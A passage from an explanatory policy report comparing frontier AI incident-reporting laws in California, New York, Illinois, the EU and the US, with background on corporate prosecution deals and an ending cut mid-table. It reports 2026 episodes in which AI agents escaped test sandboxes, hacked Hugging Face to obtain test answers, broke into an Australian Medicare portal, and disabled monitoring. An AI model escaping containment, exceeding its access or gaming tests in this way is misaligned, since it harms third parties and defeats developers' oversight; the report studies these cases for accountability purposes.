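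Researchers know less about whether DPAs and NPAs prevent further crime. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether the agreements worked. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That share is worrying, but it does not show that leniency caused the repeat offenses, because large companies have more employees who might break the law and the earlier crime may be unrelated to the later one.

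#### The case for and against deferral

Supporters of deferral usually cite Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that a conviction can destroy a company. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Prosecutors may have spared the most vulnerable companies, so this doesn't prove that convictions are safe. But it makes the argument much weaker for a company as large as Boeing. Volkswagen has kept selling cars in the United States since its guilty plea.

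Supporters have a stronger case on speed and cooperation. A company that expects a deal has a reason to hand over evidence, and it can begin reforms without waiting years for a trial. Families may also receive money sooner. Boeing paid its first $500 million into a fund in 2021, while a disputed restitution claim could have taken years.

Critics reply that companies come to treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Boeing's case supports them. Prosecutors had the company's signed confession and had found that it breached its deferred prosecution agreement, yet they offered it another agreement instead of taking it to trial. Other companies could reasonably conclude that breaking such an agreement leads to another negotiation. If prosecutors rarely carry out the threat of trial, a company has little reason to give its regulator damaging information.

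### Softer terms since 2025

On May 12, 2025, 17 days before the Boeing NPA, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti, told prosecutors to use monitors only when necessary, limit their scope and cap their fees. The division also ended some existing monitorships early. It promised not to prosecute companies that reported their own crimes and met its other conditions, replacing an earlier presumption against prosecution. Companies that narrowly missed the conditions could get an NPA with no monitor and 75% off the low end of the fine range. The department-wide policy of March 2026 extended much of this approach to other prosecutors.

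Larger rewards for confessing may lead more companies to confess, especially when several people know about a crime and the company fears that one of them will report it first. But companies that do not confess are now less likely to be given a monitor. Boeing did not voluntarily report its deception of the FAA to prosecutors, yet it was allowed to choose its own consultant instead of having a monitor.

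## What must frontier AI developers report to governments today?

Frontier AI developers must report certain serious incidents to California and to the European Union. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. No US federal law specifically requires such reports, though the federal government reviews some new models under a voluntary program.

In the three states, developers mostly have to report an incident only after a model has hurt someone. Officials learn what a developer's own tests have found mainly from summaries the developer writes.

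### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used to modify the model later. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

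A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

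SB 53 only requires developers to explain in these documents whether and how they manage the risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law sets no safety standard for the documents, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

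A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish any of this. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office collects these summaries and incident reports through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

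These summaries are the closest US law comes to making an AI developer tell a government about a danger before anyone is hurt. But the state receives a summary rather than the test results, and SB 53 does not let the office demand the full assessment. A company that has not assessed a risk has nothing to send, unless its own framework commits it to assessing that risk.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

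Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if death or bodily injury results;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"; and
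- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first kind includes the theft of a model only if the theft leads to someone's physical injury. A company would therefore not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied its most powerful model if no one was injured. The law's whistleblower chapter also counts thefts that cause property damage.

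The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only dangers to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

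The wording does not settle whether a smaller harm counts. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but only three people fell ill, California could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized and caused harm. The developer could reply that no such risk had materialized, because the harm stayed far below the threshold.

The third kind covers an injury to a single person, but SB 53 does not define "loss of control".

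Only the fourth kind requires no harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a developer does not have to report a model that lies in such a test. The model must also have deceived its developer, so deceiving only outsiders does not count. The developer is the first to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk.

Legislators narrowed the definition to meet opponents' objections, so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

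### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter limit applies only to events that meet the definition, so a developer that narrowly prevented a disaster would often have no duty to tell anyone.

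A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. This is a weakness, because Boeing's crime began when two employees realized that the FAA was relying on an outdated description and did not correct it.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general can share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The office must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027.

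SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about how they follow their frameworks. It expressly covers half-truths, which federal law covers less clearly, and it applies to statements to the public as well as to officials. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not cover silence, so it does not fill the gaps in the reporting duties.

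Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law counts as large. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, follow California's law closely, with the same thresholds, the same four kinds of incident and the same ban on misleading statements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

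Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

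#### A shorter deadline

Both states cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision, as General Motors did with its ignition switch.

New York's version is less clear. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, requires a report within 72 hours of either "a determination" that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The bill does not specify which deadline applies when the two differ. A developer could argue that the 72 hours start at its own determination, although that reading would make the second deadline almost pointless.

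#### New York's rule-making office

Developers in New York will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power, to recognize federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's.

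A developer also needs the New York office's agreement to replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can share those summaries with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries, so a warning sent to one state might never reach another. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

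#### Illinois's audits

Developers in Illinois must report an incident to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and the attorney general. Reporting to both lowers the risk that the office that needs the information never gets it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may ban note-taking.

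The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. The developer sends officials the redacted copy and can keep the redactions in place if they ask for access to the report, so the state does not automatically see more than the public does.

The audit also covers only one section of the law, which deals with frameworks, published reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor might still notice an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but the law does not require the auditor to look for one.

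Auditors who understand both AI safety and formal auditing are probably scarce, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If these auditors depend on a few large developers for business, they have a reason not to upset them.

In both states the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face this penalty. They must also file statements identifying their owners and contacts, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late.

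### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three states. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn that a powerful model is coming before anything goes wrong with it.

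Developers of these models must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
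- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is broader than California's because it requires neither loss of control over a model nor property damage approaching $1 billion.

The EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does so for companies that sign it. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

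Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, including safety test results, by the time they release the model. This report is far more detailed than the summary a California developer publishes. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. As of December 2026, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can face the same fine. Officials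 must protect any trade secrets they receive.

The main gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The EU AI Act's duties largely depend on placing a model on the market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model it never releases in Europe.

### The US federal government

#### A voluntary review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). It set up a voluntary process for the government to review new frontier models. Officials can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

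The government has nevertheless used other powers to restrict models. On June 12 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

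Export controls let the government hold back a model that already worries it, but they do not require a company to report dangers that officials don't know about. Once a company applies for an export license, the export regulations prohibit it from making misleading statements or hiding material facts. The controls also give developers a practical reason to cooperate, since a company that refuses to share its test results may fear that the government will hold back its next release.

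Outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers disclose. In November 2026 the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

#### Lying in a voluntary program

A company that joins a voluntary program still has to tell the truth in it, for example when federal testers ask whether its own tests have shown that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

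A company in a voluntary testing program can usually decline to answer the testers' questions, because such programs normally create no legal duty to disclose. Its position is weaker if the testers require participants to fill in a form that asks for all relevant results, because prosecutors could argue that the form created such a duty.

An employee who knowingly answers "no" when the tests showed the opposite probably commits a felony under Section 1001, the false-statement statute, even though the company did not have to answer.

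Half-truths are the hardest case. A developer might hand over three reassuring test reports and leave out a fourth. If it called them "our results", prosecutors could argue that the statement was false in context. They would have a much weaker case if it had said "some results", unless a rule required it to disclose the fourth.

### The duties compared

The table shows the main reporting duties as of December 2026. In the three states, a separate 24-hour limit applies to imminent danger, which the developer must report to the police or another suitable authority.

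| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law; anonymized annual totals | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation |
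| New York, incidents, from January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records law; anonymized annual totals | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois, incidents, from January 2027 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public-records law; anonymized annual totals | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
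| European Union | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | None; review is voluntary | None | Federal testers, if the developer takes part | The government has released little about the program | None for silence; up to 5 years in prison for a knowing, material lie |

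New York and Illinois also require internal-use summaries on terms similar to California's.

### Proposals to require more

#### California

OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. Developers would have to report some incidents even if nobody was injured, but the wording is aimed at hacking and would not cover a worrying result in a biology test.

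On November 18, 2026, Newsom released broader recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- require independent testing during a model's training, development and release;
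- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to be able to shut their models down, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency; and
- let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Independent testing would do the most to reduce how much governments rely on developers to be candid, because it would give outsiders access to unreleased models. Expanded incident reporting would help less if developers still decided which events to report.

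California recently passed two laws that could support such testing. One sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends the thinking behind SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but that waiting leaves people exposed, so the state should first collect evidence from the companies and then check it. It also concludes that California will have to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. This criticism is fair, because a state cannot check evidence it never receives. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the present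 definition of a serious incident leaves out much of the evidence the law was meant to gather.

#### Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), it would make a version of the three states' rules national and require developers to report to a federal official on safety incidents and how they reduce risks. Dunne compares the draft to the Consumer Product Safety Act. The draft would be weaker than that act if its definition of an incident stays as narrow as the states', because the act requires companies to report a product that could cause serious injury before it has injured anyone.

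OpenAI has proposed a similar federal law, which would adopt the three states' rules and then override them. The company calls this "reverse federalism". The law would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

Overriding state law is the most contested part of these plans. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), about a proposal from Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a federal law must replace the states' "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork. The three state laws are so alike that complying with all of them probably adds only modest cost, at least until Illinois's audits begin. But more states may follow, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also concern frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

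California, New York and Illinois have all prepared for a federal reporting rule. Their regulators can let a developer meet the state's reporting duty by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal one. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. California could accept a federal rule that didn't require developers to report to the state, so it might have to rely on the federal government to pass on a warning.

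Democrats will control the new Congress that takes office in January 2027. Many of its members want stricter AI rules, but President Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto any bill, as Londono notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

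## How have AI developers handled safety findings that governments did not have?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several worrying facts about their models that no law clearly required them to report. The companies also left governments to learn some findings late or from summaries. The main episodes raise different problems, and only California's lawsuit against OpenAI centers on alleged deception.

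| Episode | When the company knew | When governments could learn of it | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | At its release in February 2026 | At its release | Disputed judgment |
| Hugging Face hack | July 2026, after Hugging Face told OpenAI of the attack | July 21 at the latest | Gap in the law |
| Medicare portal breach | August 12 at the latest | September 10 | Delay |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | August 2026 | Partly in August, more fully in November | Disputed judgment |
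| OpenAI's safety assurances | In dispute | California sued on November 16 | Alleged deception |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required at that risk level. California's SB 53, which had taken effect a month earlier, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

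OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

OpenAI had not hidden the "high" rating. The dispute was over what the company's promise meant and how independently the model could work, and OpenAI had judged both itself. A law built on companies' own frameworks has this weakness because ambiguous promises are hard to enforce.

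### The Hugging Face hack

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with the usual protections switched off. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

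Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

#### Why California did not require a report

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena were more cautious, writing that the law arguably did not apply. The hack caused none of the harms the law lists, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of critical safety incident, a model's deception of its own developer, which has three conditions.

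- **The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
- **The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. This condition was therefore arguably met. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception.
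- **The episode must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet. The hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far from the catastrophes the law describes. Most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk somewhat.

The last condition is more open to interpretation than California's answer suggests. If agents break into a real company and their developer doesn't notice, that is decent evidence that the developer's controls might also fail against a more dangerous model. But OpenAI would have owed the state a report only if it accepted that argument.

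Arnold and Llerena object that officials need information to tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk, yet the law requires a report only if it did. Even a mandatory report would not have had to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether similar incidents had happened before.

#### What the disclosure shows

OpenAI identified itself publicly within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, sooner than the 15 days SB 53 allows for incidents it does cover. This counts in its favor, since the announcement had not named the company. But Hugging Face had already told OpenAI about the attack, so keeping quiet would have been risky. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if nobody outside the company had noticed the incident.

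The day before, OpenAI had also disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic had disclosed that when a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, the model went further than asked and reached the wider internet.

In July, KQED reported that no other frontier developer had publicly disclosed such a failure. The others may have had better controls, or they may have had similar failures and not disclosed them, and SB 53 does not give the state a way to tell which.

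Attorneys general from a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is a better test of candor because no outsider is known to have noticed the breach before OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on November 23.

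On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to disclose that an OpenAI model had gained access to the server and read some internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

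OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They began to validate the report after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

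| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI searched its own records, found the breach and reported it without being asked. The first delay reflects poor monitoring more than concealment, since there is no sign in the documents that the company knew earlier. The month-long delay that followed is harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first, as nuclear plants must when an investigation runs long.

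OpenAI also caused delay by emailing a public inbox, where its report would join the same queue as any other security tip, even though it described one of the first known break-ins by an AI agent acting on its own. A phone call to the AI Safety Institute might have saved days. OpenAI did tell the agency responsible for the portal, so this was not selective disclosure of the kind Boeing practiced.

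Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its government hopes to introduce one in 2027. SB 53 would probably not have required a report either, for much the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. Had its 15-day limit applied, the report would have been due by August 27. Under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will use from January, it would have been due by August 15. Both laws also name an office to receive reports, which would have dealt with the inbox problem.

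### How fast is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's case concerns an estimate of how much AI models speed up the work of building their successors, rather than an incident. Such a speedup could bring dangerous abilities sooner than governments expect. Only Anthropic has the data to measure the speedup, because much of the work involves models the company has not released.

#### Two versions of one report

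In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on its models, which said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup of more than two times "seems plausible".

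Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a California nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote separately that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated one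 for automated research.

The public statement was not false on this evidence, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But the statement left out how close to two the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. Since Anthropic privately thought the estimate could be too high or too low, this looks more like a disagreement over how to present an uncertain number than an attempt to mislead. The omission still mattered, because readers could not tell that a small error in the estimate would change the answer.

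#### What METR could not publish

METR also published a longer study, based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and around 15 interviews with its staff. It concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

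That result does not by itself refute the August report. METR measured how quickly the models were improving compared with an earlier period, while Anthropic had estimated how much AI sped up its research. METR's figure was also for a later date.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

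METR could at least tell readers that redactions had affected its evidence, which a company reporting on itself would not have to do. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models.

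A less intrusive review went more smoothly. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had less sensitive information to reveal.

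Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good one for keeping details from competitors but a much weaker one for keeping them from a government, which could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. No US law specifically required the company to publish an estimate of its research speed or to give METR access. Outsiders cannot see how much Anthropic's confidential summaries to California disclose.

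### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

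The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. The state can therefore challenge what OpenAI told the public even if the company had no duty to report the hack.

#### The assurances in dispute

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of giving misleading assurances about how safely it developed and tested its models. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

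| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the hack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out | It knew that its safeguards were insufficient and kept testing |
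| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim told it, days later |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and removed protections during experiments |

OpenAI itself said that it had switched off protections for the test and that its agents had escaped, and those facts are not in serious dispute. The dispute is over what the company knew when it made the assurances. Missing a warning sign is poor monitoring, but continuing to promise constant oversight after seeing the sign would be much worse. California may not need to prove what OpenAI knew to win on the advertising claims, because its unfair competition law generally requires that statements were likely to deceive people, not that the company meant to.

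According to the state's complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear how serious these incidents were, and some may have been minor, but officials apparently learned the number only by investigating. The state also says that agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

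OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the hack with an "extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards.

The complaint about incentives is reasonable, because Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A rival that published nothing would have given the state less to quote. But the state objects to reassuring statements that OpenAI could have qualified or left out, and is not suing merely because the company published bad news.

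#### The dispute over the subpoenas

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, including by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly responded to subpoenas with a little publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

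If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI was withholding information, which is different from lying about it. Companies often contest the scope of a subpoena, and an official who receives a redacted document can see that something is missing. The FAA group that Boeing misled had no such sign. California knows what to ask for, and a judge can decide how much OpenAI must hand over.

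## How would these duties apply to dangerous-capability findings and internal risk judgments?

An AI developer can usually withhold a dangerous-capability finding from the government legally, as long as it says nothing false or misleading about the finding. US laws set reporting deadlines for certain incidents but not for test results. No law requires executives to report their private opinions about their models, but an executive who gives officials an insincere opinion is lying about a fact, namely what they believe.

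### Eight duties

The Boeing, Volkswagen and other cases support eight duties of candor. Of these, only the duty not to lie fully binds AI developers today. The state laws in the table are those of California, New York and Illinois, with the last two applying from January 2027.

| Duty | Case that supports it | Is it law for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
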